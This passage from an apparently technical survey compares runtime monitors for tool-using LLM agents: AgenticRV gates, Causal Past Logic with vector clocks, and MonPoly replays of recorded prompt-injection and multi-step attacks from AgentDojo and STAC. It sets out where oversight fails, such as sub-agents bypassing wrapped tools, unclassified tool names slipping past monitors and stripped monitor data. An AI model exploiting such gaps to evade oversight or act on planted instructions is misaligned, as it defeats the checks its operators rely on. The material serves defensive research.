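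1. An adapter, which is code attached to one framework or protocol, holds the tool call and creates an event with an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and data.
2. Projection selects the fields that each monitor may receive. The monitor for the first rule gets the tool's name but never the text of a report.
3. Abstraction converts those fields into the monitor's own input, here "remediate is true".
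4. The monitor updates its state and returns a verdict in its own vocabulary.
5. The library translates the verdict into permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
6. A decision manager combines the answers under the company's policy. For example, one rejection may be enough to block.
7. The adapter runs the call or drops it, and records the outcome as another event.

The policy uses a monitor's translated verdict, never the original, so a company can replace a monitor without changing any decisions as long as the new one's translated verdicts are the same and arrive in time.

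Steps 2 and 3 depend on the application, so somebody has to configure them by hand. For the incident agent, the abstraction took 57 lines of code, plus a 15-line helper to classify reports. The library checks that a configuration has the right structure, but not that each monitor receives enough information to evaluate its rule.

### Histories that look alike

Ferrando defines "enough information" precisely. Let *b*(τ) be the correct answer after a trace τ, and obs(τ) the input that reaches the monitor. The observation is sufficient if, for any two traces τ and τ′ that can occur:

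obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′)

A monitor that is always right can exist if and only if this condition holds. A monitor returns the same answer for any two traces that produce the same input, so if the correct answers differ, it is wrong for one of them. If the condition holds, all traces that produce a given input have the same correct answer, and the monitor can return that one. The check at the mail agent in the first section failed because its input was the same with and without a manager's approval.

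Ferrando tested the condition on a program that records approvals through a LangGraph tool and sends reports through an MCP server. A report on an incident needs an earlier approval for the same incident. Each configuration faced six unsafe reporting requests and two safe ones:

| What the approval monitor receives | Unsafe reports sent | Safe reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, with incident identifiers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
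| The same events without the identifiers | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| MCP events only, with identifiers | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Without identifiers, "approve A, then report on B" looked the same to the monitor as "approve A, then report on A", so the gate released the report on B. With only MCP events, the monitor received no approvals, so the gate blocked every report.

Filtering can also change a rule that counts steps. In the incident example, the approval may be at most six steps old when the agent applies the fix, and the checkpoint at most three. Each tool call adds one step when it starts and another when it finishes. Suppose somebody decides that diagnostics are irrelevant to the rule and filters them out:

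| Event | Step, with diagnostics | Step, without diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Approval finishes | 1 | 1 |
| Two diagnostic calls start and finish | 2–5 | not counted |
| Checkpoint starts | 6 | 2 |
| Checkpoint finishes | 7 | 3 |
| Agent asks to apply the fix | 8 | 4 |

The gate refuses the fix when all events are counted, because the approval is then seven steps old. Without the diagnostics, the approval is only three steps old and the gate allows the fix. A growing call graph has the opposite effect, since an approval may go stale within seconds if 50 sub-agents add steps to the same count. A limit in minutes would avoid both problems, but the monitor would need timestamps.

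### A blocked attempt is not a violation

Suppose the mail agent tries to email a summary of record *r* without approval, and the gate blocks it. A manager then approves the release, and the agent tries again. A monitor for G ¬unapproved ("there is never an unapproved request") has already reached the verdict "violated", and definite verdicts are permanent. If the gate blocks whenever the verdict is "violated", it will refuse the second email and everything after it.

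That may be right for a task the company wants to abort, but otherwise it causes false refusals. Ferrando solves this by distinguishing attempts from completed effects. The audit record lists the blocked email as an attempt but not as an effect. The gate then checks only whether the current request is acceptable given the relevant history. A separate audit monitor can still report that an agent tried to break the rule.

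Resetting the monitor after each refusal would be unsafe, because it could erase an approval or a withdrawal that later decisions depend on.

### When blocking prevents every violation

For a gate that can only allow or block, Ferrando proves a conditional guarantee. Let *L* be the set of safe sequences of completed effects. The empty sequence is in *L*, and so is every beginning of a sequence in *L*. If *u* is the sequence of effects so far and *x* is the effect an agent requests, the gate has to determine whether *ux* is in *L*. Every sequence of completed effects stays in *L* if:

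1. every effect passes through a gate;
2. the system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so *u* is up to date when the gate decides;
3. a mandatory monitor rejects every *x* that would make *ux* unsafe, and the gate waits for its answer;
4. a rejection or a failure always stops the effect.

The proof is by induction. Before the first effect, the sequence is empty and therefore safe. Now suppose *u* is safe and an agent requests *x*. If the gate blocks *x*, the sequence is still *u*. If the gate releases *x*, the sequence becomes *ux*, which is safe by assumptions 3 and 4. The sequence is safe in both cases, so it stays safe after any number of requests.

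The proof does not depend on the shape of the call graph or on which agents are in it, but its assumptions are hard to keep true as the graph grows.

**Every effect passes through a gate.** AgenticRV controls only calls that go through its wrappers, so a new tool or agent needs a wrapper before its first use. A sub-agent that opens its own connection to a mail server would bypass the gate, and agents sometimes find tools that bypass a check. Putting the gate at the company's outgoing mail server would cover unwrapped agents, but the server would still need the history from elsewhere.

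Suppose a rule allows one email per customer, and two sub-agents ask to email the same customer at the same moment. Both checks find that no email has gone out, so both emails go. An ordered log does not prevent this. The system has to check and release each email in a single uninterruptible step, or somebody has to show that concurrent requests can't break the rule.

A monitor meant to reject every unsafe effect can miss some if its abstraction was written before the run. For example, the abstraction may recognise outgoing mail by the tool name "send_email". If an agent then finds a tool called "share_document", the monitor would treat its use as a neutral step. The company could count every unfamiliar tool as outgoing until someone has classified it, though this would cause more false refusals.

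AgenticRV lets the company choose what happens when a monitor doesn't answer in time. The guarantee holds only if AgenticRV is set to block in that case. A larger graph sends more requests to the same monitors, so timeouts may become more common, and each one could block an action that should have been allowed.

### Which boundaries can hold an action

The adapters can hold some operations and only observe others:

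| Adapter | Operations it can hold | Events it can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | starting a graph, explicit state updates, calls to guarded tools | steps inside the graph, exposed routes, model calls, checkpoints, retries, errors |
| MCP | opening a session, tool calls, reading resources | results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | discovery, outgoing messages, task requests, subscriptions, cancellation requests | status updates, finished work, responses, failures |

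An operation in the middle column must go through AgenticRV's wrapper, and for MCP and A2A the company must also set the adapter to intercept requests. LangGraph users can also use the add-on described in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, which can pause a proposed tool call until a person decides.

Neither column covers what happens inside a remote agent. A company can hold the message that delegates a task to a vendor's agent, but not the tool calls that agent then makes.

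A2A offers a partial remedy. Ghumare explains that a remote agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause its task and ask the caller, which can agree, refuse or pass the request to its own caller. Pausing does not itself authorise anything, and neither side may assume that a credential given during one pause covers later messages in the task. But the remote agent decides when to ask, so the company cannot rely on this as a gate.

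Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional addition in which a remote agent lists its tool calls and its calls to other agents, with those agents' own lists nested inside. This could help a monitor detect violations after the calls have happened, but only if the remote agent supports the addition and reports honestly.

### Testing two monitors together

Ferrando's main experiment used the incident agent with two monitors. Reelay, an existing monitor for temporal logic, checked the approval and the checkpoint. It also rejected reports that the application had labelled as secret, without receiving their text. The report monitor, a short program, searched the text for a marker of a secret key and compared the destination with a list of permitted addresses.

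Seven scripted runs produced 34 requests, of which 6 were unsafe and 28 were safe. With no monitor, all six unsafe requests went through. Each monitor alone missed two:

| Unsafe request | Reelay alone | Report monitor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fix without approval | blocked | missed |
| Fix with a stale approval | blocked | missed |
| Report to a forbidden destination | missed | blocked |
| Secret report, labelled as secret (two requests) | blocked | blocked |
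| Secret report, wrongly labelled as public | missed | blocked |

Together they blocked all six. No configuration blocked a safe request, including public reports that the agent sent after a refusal.

These results show that the parts work together but do not measure how much safer the library would make real agents. Ferrando wrote the rules and the requests, and no language model chose the actions. In four further runs, each with a different scenario, a small model (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters) chose the actions. The monitor blocked the intended action in the three unsafe scenarios and let the safe one finish.

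The timing tests used monitors that answer immediately, so they measure only the library's overhead. A LangGraph program with one step took 0.22 milliseconds by itself, 0.92 with the library attached, and 1.33 with one monitor. Adding eight monitors at a guarded tool raised the time from 0.30 to 1.17 milliseconds. Ferrando did not measure network delays or concurrent requests, which matter most when hundreds of sub-agents share the same monitors.

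### What tracing standards record about delegation

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to record what their software does. It stores each timed step as a "span", and spans from one request share a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and calling agents and for running tools. The span for an agent call can include the agent's name, identifier and version, as well as the conversation and the model. It has no standard field for who authorised the work or whether a person approved it. The conventions are also unfinished and, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

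Spans from different components can be linked only if each caller passes on the trace identifier. An accepted proposal for the Model Context Protocol specifies the names of the fields that carry it in MCP messages, and Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends sending it in HTTP headers. Some systems do not yet pass it on. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that each write a separate log, so an engineer has to combine the logs to follow one request.

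Even complete links would not show which delegation an action belongs to. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, give an example with five actions by one agent: two reads and a write in a document store, and a search and a post in the messaging service Slack. Each action has its own trace identifier. The actions could belong to one delegation, to two (one per service) or to five, and the records would be identical. (An earlier example in the paper fails, because its two supposedly different assignments pick out the same three actions.)

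Mishra and Sharad prove that this ambiguity always remains if no recorded field depends on the delegation. The result follows almost directly from that assumption, but it matters for path rules because a monitor that reads only these records cannot reliably tell whether an email belongs to a delegation that includes an approval or to one that doesn't. In their simulations, the median delegation was split into 35 unconnected groups of actions in one workflow and 55 in another, but formed a single group in a third workflow. They chose the settings to stress the records, so real systems may be less fragmented.

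A field for a delegation identifier is not enough. When an agent delegates part of its work, the new identifier must be linked to the old one, and somebody must control who may issue identifiers. It must also be possible to tell a missing identifier from a missing record. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between agents and tools that attaches the identifier to each call and marks calls that lack one. It is for reconstructing events afterwards, not for blocking them.

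### The example rule in AgenticRV

To check the rule about customer record *r*, the company would wrap the database, the approval tool, the handoffs between agents and the mail agent's sending tool. The monitor would receive each completed read and approval, with its record and task identifiers, and every attempt to send an email outside the company.

In the original trace, the monitor has recorded a read of *r* but no approval when the mail agent tries to send the summary, so the gate blocks the email. If the manager then approves the release of *r*, a second attempt succeeds. Unlike SafeTree, AgenticRV can tie the approval to *r*, because its events can include the arguments of a call.

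In Ferrando's experiment, the application set a task identifier and the nested calls inherited it. In the company's system, the intake agent would have to send the identifier with the A2A message, and the summarising agent it found in the registry would have to pass it on to the mail agent. If the summarising agent drops it, the gate receives an email it can't match to a task. Refusing such emails is safe but would also block summaries that a manager has approved.

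A separate monitor for each task is not enough if a task handles several records, because one approval would release them all. The company could connect a monitor whose rules quantify over records. AgenticRV's interface allows such a monitor, although Ferrando tested only Reelay and the report checker.

If the summarising agent belongs to an outside firm, the A2A adapter can hold the message that delegates the summary, so the company could apply the same rule there.

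All of this assumes that one central event layer receives and orders the events. If the approval reaches one machine and the email leaves from another, the central layer may receive the two events in a different order from the one in which they happened. A late approval event would cause a false refusal, and a late withdrawal event could let a forbidden email through.

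## Causal Past Logic: rules when no agent sees the whole run

Bollig designed Causal Past Logic (CPL) for language-model agents that run at the same time and exchange messages. Each agent has its own monitor, which evaluates a rule using only the information that has reached that agent, so CPL doesn't need a central event layer like the one in AgenticRV. The result of the evaluation determines what the agent does next.

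### One workflow, one program per agent

CPL extends ZipperGen, a Python framework that Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A programmer writes one global workflow that specifies which agent sends what to whom, and ZipperGen derives a separate program for each agent. Model calls, tool calls and human decisions are black boxes in the workflow. The pattern of messages around them is predictable even though their results are not.

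Every branch and loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which way to go. ZipperGen makes the owner send its decision to every other agent that takes part in the branches. Some message of this kind is unavoidable. For example, if agent A tosses a coin until it gets tails, and agent B must take one step for every heads, B can't work out how many steps to take unless A messages it after each toss. Standard session types require an agent that receives no such message to behave consistently in every branch. ZipperGen doesn't need this restriction.

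Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs cannot deadlock, in the sense that every partial run has some continuation that completes the workflow. They checked the proof in Lean. A model call that never returns can still keep other agents waiting, and the researchers leave timeouts for future work.

### The latest event visible from here

Bollig's example is a code review with four agents. The Orchestrator sends a new version of the code to the TestRunner and the Security agent, which check it at the same time and may send updated results later. When the Orchestrator proposes a version for merging, the Committer may merge it only if, as far as it can tell from the messages it has received, the tests passed with no later failure, the security scan cleared the code with no later critical issue, and both results concern the proposed version.

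"As far as it can tell" is defined in terms of causal order. Event *e* is in the causal past of event *f* if they are the same event or a chain of steps leads from *e* to *f*. Each step goes from one event of an agent to that agent's next event, or from the sending of a message to its receipt. Two different events are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction. An event is visible from *f* if it is in *f*'s causal past.

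CPL adds two expressions to the past-time operators "previous" and "since":

- @B(φ) is true if φ holds at the latest event of agent B visible from here.
- @B.*x* is the value that the variable *x* had at that event.

If no event of B is visible, @B(φ) is false, and so is any comparison that uses @B.*x*. The Committer's condition on the tests is then:

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

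The first part compares the version the TestRunner was working on with the version now up for merging. The second checks that the TestRunner's own history contains a pass with no failure or restart since. The condition on the Security agent has the same form, with "cleared" in place of "passed" and "critical" in place of "failed".

The "pending" status prevents an old test pass from counting for a new version. When the TestRunner starts on a new version, it changes the version number and sets its status to "pending" in a single event. If it instead went straight from a pass on version 1 to "checking" on version 2, the version numbers would match, the old pass would still count, and the Committer could merge version 2 untested. The rule therefore depends on the TestRunner recording its work correctly, which the logic can't ensure.

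### A test failure still in transit

Each monitor uses a vector clock, a list with one counter per agent, to work out which events are visible. The counter for agent B is the number of B's events in the causal past. For each agent, the monitor also stores the truth value of every part of the rules, and the values of any variables the rules mention, as of that agent's latest visible event.

The monitor updates this information at every event:

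1. If the event is the receipt of a message, the monitor compares the message's clock with its own. For each agent on which the message is ahead, it copies the counter and the stored values from the message.
2. It adds one to its own agent's counter.
3. It evaluates the rules and stores the results. For "since", it needs only the result from its agent's previous event.
4. If the event is the sending of a message, it attaches its clock and stored values.

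The following run leaves out the messages that handed out the code and the Security agent, which has cleared version 2. The clock lists the counters for the Orchestrator, the TestRunner and the Committer, in that order. The last column gives the second part of the test condition, as the acting agent's monitor evaluates it.

| Event | Clock | Passed, with no failure or restart since |
|---|---|---|
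| 1. TestRunner starts on version 2 | 0, 1, 0 | false |
| 2. TestRunner records a pass | 0, 2, 0 | true |
| 3. TestRunner sends the pass to the Committer | 0, 3, 0 | true |
| 4. Committer receives the pass | 0, 3, 1 | true |
| 5. TestRunner finds a failure in a further test | 0, 4, 0 | false |
| 6. TestRunner sends the failure to the Committer | 0, 5, 0 | false |
| 7. Orchestrator sends the proposal to merge version 2 | 1, 0, 0 | false (no TestRunner event visible) |
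| 8. Committer receives the proposal | 1, 3, 2 | true |
| 9. Committer decides to merge | 1, 3, 3 | true |
| 10. Committer receives the failure | 1, 5, 4 | false |

At event 9, the Committer's counter for the TestRunner is 3, so the latest visible TestRunner event is the one that sent the pass. The merge goes ahead even though the failure has already happened and a message about it is on its way.

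The counters also protect against messages that arrive out of order. If the failure message had arrived before the pass message, the Committer would have received a TestRunner count of 5 and then a count of 3. Its monitor would have kept the values that came with the 5, and the Committer would have refused the merge. A simpler Committer that acted on whichever report arrived last would have merged.

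### A justified decision can still be wrong

Bollig notes that a monitor reading a log of all events in the order they were sent would have found the failure and blocked the merge. Under CPL the merge is correct, because the rule covers only the Committer's causal past, which doesn't include the failure. This is a reasonable standard for judging the Committer, which acted properly on the information it had. A company that wants no broken code merged needs a different guarantee that covers the whole system at the moment of the merge.

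The failure happened before the merge in real time, but no message connects the two, so vector clocks treat them as concurrent. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) proves this more generally for programs that share memory. If one operation finishes before another begins but no information passes between them, vector clocks do not capture the order. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) classes a similar situation in multi-agent systems as an error it calls "stale generation", in which one agent reads a value, a second agent changes it, and the first then commits work based on the old value.

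Every event in the causal past really did happen, so a check can reliably confirm that a required approval took place. If a rule instead requires that something has *not* happened, such as a later failure, the check can confirm only that the messages don't show it. Bollig's lecture notes on runtime verification use a stricter standard, under which an observer knows a fact only if it holds in every run that fits the observations. By that standard, the Committer would never know that there has been no failure since the last report, because a run with an unreported failure would look the same to it.

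The central log in this comparison is an ideal one. A real log also receives its events through messages, and the failure could be late there too. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) show in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* that no design avoids the problem completely. If messages can be arbitrarily late or lost, and a violation can only be established from events at two or more places, no monitor can have all three of these properties:

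- it never reports a false all-clear or a false alarm;
- it never answers "unknown";
- it always answers by its deadline.

Applied to the merge, the proof would compare two runs. In one, the TestRunner finds a failure, but the message reporting it is lost. In the other, the TestRunner finds no failure. The Committer receives the same messages in both runs, so a monitor that must return yes or no by a deadline gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. CPL always returns a prompt yes or no because its answer is only about the visible past.

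Kekatos and colleagues give up the second property and let the monitor answer "unknown". Agents number their events and regularly report the latest number, with the time. In the example, a report sent after event 6 would show that the TestRunner has had at least five events, while the Committer has received information on only three. The Committer could then wait. In experiments with a robot swarm planned by a language model, this protocol never gave a false all-clear, while a coordinator that used whatever information had arrived gave three false all-clears. The protocol requires at least one message per agent in every reporting period, even from agents with nothing to report, and an agent that stops reporting can hold up a merge.

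A ZipperGen workflow could get part of this benefit by making the Committer ask the TestRunner for its current status before merging. The reply would bring any earlier failure into the Committer's causal past. The TestRunner could still find a failure between its reply and the merge, unless the workflow also made it pause until the merge was done.

Causal order also misses influence that passes outside the workflow's messages, because CPL's monitors exchange information only through those messages. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread between agents through a shared record of submissions. The vector clocks don't record influence through a file like that unless the programmer models every read and write of the file as a message.

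### The proof and the costs

Bollig's correctness theorem states that, at every event, the agent's own monitor computes the same value for each rule as the logic assigns. The theorem holds for every possible run and does not require messages to arrive in the order they were sent. It assumes that each message delivers the monitor data its sender attached, so it doesn't cover an agent that strips or forges this data.

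Lean checked the definitions of runs and rules, the way the monitor updates its clock and stored values, and the theorem. The Lean proof does not cover the bounds on memory, the step from mathematical functions to finite tables, or the Python program that implements the algorithm.

The measured costs were small for the code review and grew with the number of agents and conditions:

| Rule | Agents | Time per event (ms) | Monitor data per message (KB) |
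|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | 0.05–0.07 | 1.2 |
| 16 conditions, 4 variables | 2 | 0.14–0.16 | 1.1 |
| 16 conditions, 4 variables | 32 | 0.21–0.56 | 17.0 |
| 128 conditions, 128 variables | 8 | 1.98–2.98 | 58.0 |

The times exclude encoding and transmitting the messages. These times would hardly matter next to a language model's response time, but the message size might. For a fixed rule, the stored values take one row per agent, so message size should grow linearly with the number of agents. Between 2 and 32 agents, each extra agent added 0.53 KB. Extrapolating to 256 agents gives about 136 KB per message, though nobody has measured this. If each of those agents sent ten messages, the run would carry about 350 MB of monitoring data.

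Monitors for PT-DTL, an older logic that CPL builds on, save space by keeping entries only for the agents that the rules mention. Bollig says the same approach would work for CPL. The merge rule mentions two agents, so its data could stay small even in a large system. A rule that *some* agent has given approval needs much more data, because in CPL it expands into one condition for each agent. With a row and a condition for each agent, the table grows with the square of the number of agents.

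Bollig also tested whether a coding agent could write rules in CPL, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. The agent got a short description in prose and ZipperGen's standard guide, which has no example of a temporal operator. There were two tasks, with three runs each:

- **Read another agent's variable.** All three runs produced the right rule.
- **Check another agent's history for a pass with no failure since.** Two runs looked up "since" in the code's documentation and produced a correct rule. The third first misspelled the operator, which ZipperGen rejected. It then put "since" outside the @ expression, so that the rule followed the wrong agent's history. The coding agent's own tests exposed this mistake and it fixed the rule.

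All three final rules for the second task gave the right answer on each of the 27 possible histories of three status updates. Six runs are too few to estimate a success rate. Neither task involved matching a result to the right version, and a mistake there could let untested code through in the code review. The misplaced "since" is also worrying because the rule was valid and ZipperGen accepted it.

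### When the set of agents changes

CPL's biggest limitation for call graphs that form at run time is that the workflow and its agents are fixed before the run. The vector clock needs a counter for each agent, and a rule has to name the agents it refers to.

ZipperGen partly works around this. During a run, a workflow step can ask a language model to write another workflow with newly created worker agents. ZipperGen checks the new workflow for errors, derives the workers' programs and runs them, with the same guarantee against deadlock. The new workflow can't read the outer workflow's variables or contact its agents, and it returns only a final result.

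Bollig and colleagues tried this with six models, which had to divide an arithmetic calculation among three workers. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow at the first attempt in all ten of its runs, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied an instruction about division by zero. Three smaller models never produced a valid workflow in up to eight attempts per run. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better, but a workflow can still be free of deadlocks and do the wrong thing.

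The isolation also limits CPL, because a rule in the outer workflow can use the returned result but can't refer to the latest event of a worker inside. To let rules follow a path through agents that appear during the run, a system would need clocks that can grow, monitors for the new agents, and a reliable record of which agents have joined.

**Clocks that can grow.** Almeida, Baquero and Fonte, in *Interval Tree Clocks*, replace the fixed list of counters with shares of the interval from 0 to 1. The first agent owns the whole interval. When it creates another agent, it gives away half of its share, without asking anyone else or needing a new unique name. For example:

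1. The intake agent creates a summarising agent and keeps the left half of the interval. All counts are 0.
2. The intake agent records an approval and raises the count on its half, so its clock is (1, 0). The summarising agent starts work, and its clock is (0, 1). Each clock is higher in one place, so the two events are concurrent.
3. The intake agent tells the summarising agent about the approval. The summarising agent takes the higher count in each half, which gives (1, 1), and raises its own half for the receipt, which gives (1, 2).
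4. This clock is at least as high as (1, 0) everywhere, so the approval is in the causal past of the receipt.

An agent that finishes can hand its share to any other agent. In simulations with 128 participants that constantly split and merged, these clocks averaged under 2,900 bytes each, compared with 2,560 for a conventional clock that stores a long unique name for each participant. With a fixed set of participants, they took just over 170 bytes each. The saving would apply only to the clock. CPL's monitors would still need to store a row of values for each agent, and rules would still need a way to refer to an agent whose name the programmer didn't have.

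**Monitors for new agents.** Aceto, Attard and colleagues (2024) describe RIARC in *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)*. RIARC creates a monitor whenever a process starts another process, and removes the monitor when it has nothing left to do. Their programs run in Erlang, a language for systems with many small processes. A new process's first events go to its parent's monitor, because its own monitor takes a moment to start. The parent's monitor forwards these events to the new monitor. The new monitor handles all of them before the events it has collected itself, so it gets the process's complete history in order.

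In tests with up to 100,000 worker processes, a single central monitor ran out of memory and crashed at around 70,000 workers under a steady load, while RIARC kept working. With 5,000 long-running workers under a steady load, RIARC nearly tripled the average response time, to 98 milliseconds, but monitors built into the workers raised it further, to 116 milliseconds.

RIARC gives each monitor the events of one process or a chosen group, and doesn't itself evaluate rules that combine what separate monitors have collected. It observes events without delaying them, so it can't block them. It also assumes that no messages get lost and that the runtime reports every new process. Erlang reports new processes automatically, but an agent found through a registry search has no parent in the system. If another company runs that agent, its events may not be available.

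**A record of who has joined.** Suppose a rule requires every agent that received a customer's record to confirm that it has deleted its copy. If a monitor has no information about an agent that joined a minute ago, it will count the confirmations as complete when one is missing. Kekatos and colleagues show that the monitor can't detect a change in membership unless somebody reports it as a separate event. Until the monitor can establish the membership, it should return "unknown" for rules that depend on the number of agents.

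### The example rule in Causal Past Logic

For the rule about customer record *r*, the company would write a workflow with a manager, an intake agent, a summarising agent and a mail agent. The mail agent would own the decision to send, under this condition:

¬@Intake(P read) ∨ @Manager(status ≠ withdrawn S status = approved)

Here P means "once", so the condition allows the email if no read of *r* by the intake agent is visible, or if the manager's latest visible event shows an approval that still stands.

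The first half matches the cautious definition of "derived from *r*" exactly, because that definition covers everything with the read in its causal past. If text from *r* has reached the mail agent through the workflow's messages, the read is visible there, however thoroughly the summarising agent has paraphrased the text.

In the original trace, the mail agent can see the read but no event of the manager, so it doesn't send the summary. In the second run, the manager's approval reaches the intake agent before it delegates the work. The monitor data then travels with the task to the summarising agent and on to the mail agent. The manager doesn't have to contact the mail agent, whereas a session-type protocol would require it to. SafeTree's headers carry a monitor's state in a similar way, but only when each caller waits for a response.

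As in AgenticRV, news of an approval or a withdrawal may reach the gate too late. Since withdrawals are probably rare, the company could have the mail agent check with the manager's approval system before each release, and accept the small risk that the manager withdraws approval between the system's answer and the sending of the email.

Runs that involve several records are harder to handle. The company could store the number of the record under review, as the code review does with versions, but @Manager.record gives only the latest value. Once the manager turned to another record, the mail agent would refuse an email about *r* even though the approval still stood. Bollig suggests using separate agents for simultaneous reviews, or storage with an entry for each item.

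The summarising agent that the intake agent finds in a registry isn't part of the workflow. The intake agent could call it as a black-box tool and pass the finished summary to the mail agent. The rule would then work, but the summarising agent could no longer hand its work directly to the mail agent, as it does in the original trace. If it did so anyway, without passing on the monitor data, the mail agent wouldn't see the read of *r*, and the condition above would allow the email. The mail agent should therefore refuse any request without monitor data.

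## MonPoly on recorded attacks: rules that quantify over data

Causal Past Logic is awkward to use when one task involves several customer records. MonPoly, which David Basin and colleagues presented in 2011, is a monitor designed for rules over data, such as a rule that matches each approval to the right record.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on runs that other researchers had recorded. No agent ran during the study, so the results show what a monitor would have detected, but not how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

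### Rules for every object, with time limits

MonPoly's rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "First-order" means that a rule can apply to every object *a* (∀*a*), as in LTL-FO+, and "metric" means that it can set time limits. In MFOTL, the rule that every destructive action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object is:

G ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → P approved(*a*))

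To accept only approvals from the last 24 hours, the author of the rule replaces P with P[0, 24]. The following run shows the difference:

| Hour | Event | With P | With P[0, 24] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manager approves clearing folder A | holds | holds |
| 12 | Agent clears folder A | holds | holds |
| 13 | Agent clears folder B, which it has just created | violated for B | violated for B |
| 48 | Agent clears folder A again | holds | violated for A |

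The rule covers folder B although nobody knew about it beforehand. MonPoly looks for violations, which here are values of *a* that make "destructive(*a*), and never approved(*a*)" true. Only an object in the current event can do so, so the monitor looks that object up in its stored set of approvals. It reports the object if it finds no approval, then continues with the next event. MonPoly would reject "never approved(*a*)" alone as a formula to monitor, because it is true of infinitely many objects. The time limit saves memory because the monitor can delete approvals more than 24 hours old.

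Two other monitors, VeriMon and DejaVu, handle similar rules. VeriMon uses the same logic as MonPoly, and its algorithm has a computer-checked correctness proof. DejaVu uses a different method, and its standard version does not support time limits in rules. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), DejaVu found five of the six violations in a set of simulated medical evacuations, while MonPoly could check the complete rules, including their time limits.

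### Replaying the recordings

The recordings came from three public benchmarks:

- AgentDojo tests attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Its simulated tasks cover banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and each run has a label showing whether the attack succeeded.
- STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless one by one and lead up to a harmful last step.
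- R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' behaviour, of which people labelled 301 unsafe and 270 safe.

The replay worked as follows:

1. A script sorted tool calls into five risky classes: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. It did this by looking for certain words in each tool's name. Words such as "approve" and "confirm" marked approvals.
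2. The script wrote these events to a log and left out all other calls.
3. A monitor checked the log against five general rules, each requiring an approval before one class of action.
4. The researchers compared the alarms with the benchmark's labels.

Sorting tools by name is error-prone. The script originally treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. The same letters occur in "Slack", so inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this and a similar mistake with read-only tools raised the share of AgentDojo attacks detected from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected script agreed with the researchers' labels for 47 of 54 tools.

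In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The rules raise no alarm because they count the tool's name as an approval, although the name is no evidence that a person agreed. The log also records the chain's number instead of the deleted object, so one approval covers every later action in the chain. As tested, the general rules therefore didn't use MFOTL's ability to match approvals to objects.

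### What the general rules detected

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and the researchers' own checker all reported the same 347 violations on STAC. The AgentDojo figures come from runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they test the monitor but provide little evidence about the safety of current models. Across recordings from 22 models, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks.

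Nearly all the missed STAC attacks end in an action outside the five classes, such as a calendar change. Most of the unsafe R-Judge records involve harmful text, such as bad advice, which rules about tool calls can't detect.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, then in 10,000 runs the monitor would correctly flag about 70 attacks and wrongly flag about 2,900 harmless runs, so only one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules to pick out runs for a person to review, not to block actions.

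The rules perform this way because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. Every action therefore counts as unapproved, and the five rules amount to a ban on risky kinds of action. A list of tool names would have produced the same alarms. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is part of the agent's job.

For prevention, the timing of an alarm matters too. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came:

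- before the final harmful call in 1,012 runs (52.4%), typically one call earlier;
- at that call in 342 runs (17.7%);
- never in 577 runs (29.9%).

A gate could still stop the harm if the alarm came at the harmful call. However, the study counts any alarm in the run, so some early alarms may have concerned a legitimate step in the user's task. In STAC, 297 attacks triggered an alarm only at the last step and 57 triggered one earlier, which is expected because the chains are designed to look harmless until the end.

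### Binding the rule to a payee

To reduce false alarms, the researchers wrote rules that use the data in each call. For example, an agent might call the same tools in two banking runs to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier whose account appears among the past transactions. In the other, an email contains a planted request to pay an account that appears nowhere else.

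The new rule requires every payee *p* to have appeared earlier in the account data:

G ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → P known(*p*))

The researchers compared it with the general rule about moving money, and did the same for a rule about email recipients:

| Rule | Attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
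| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

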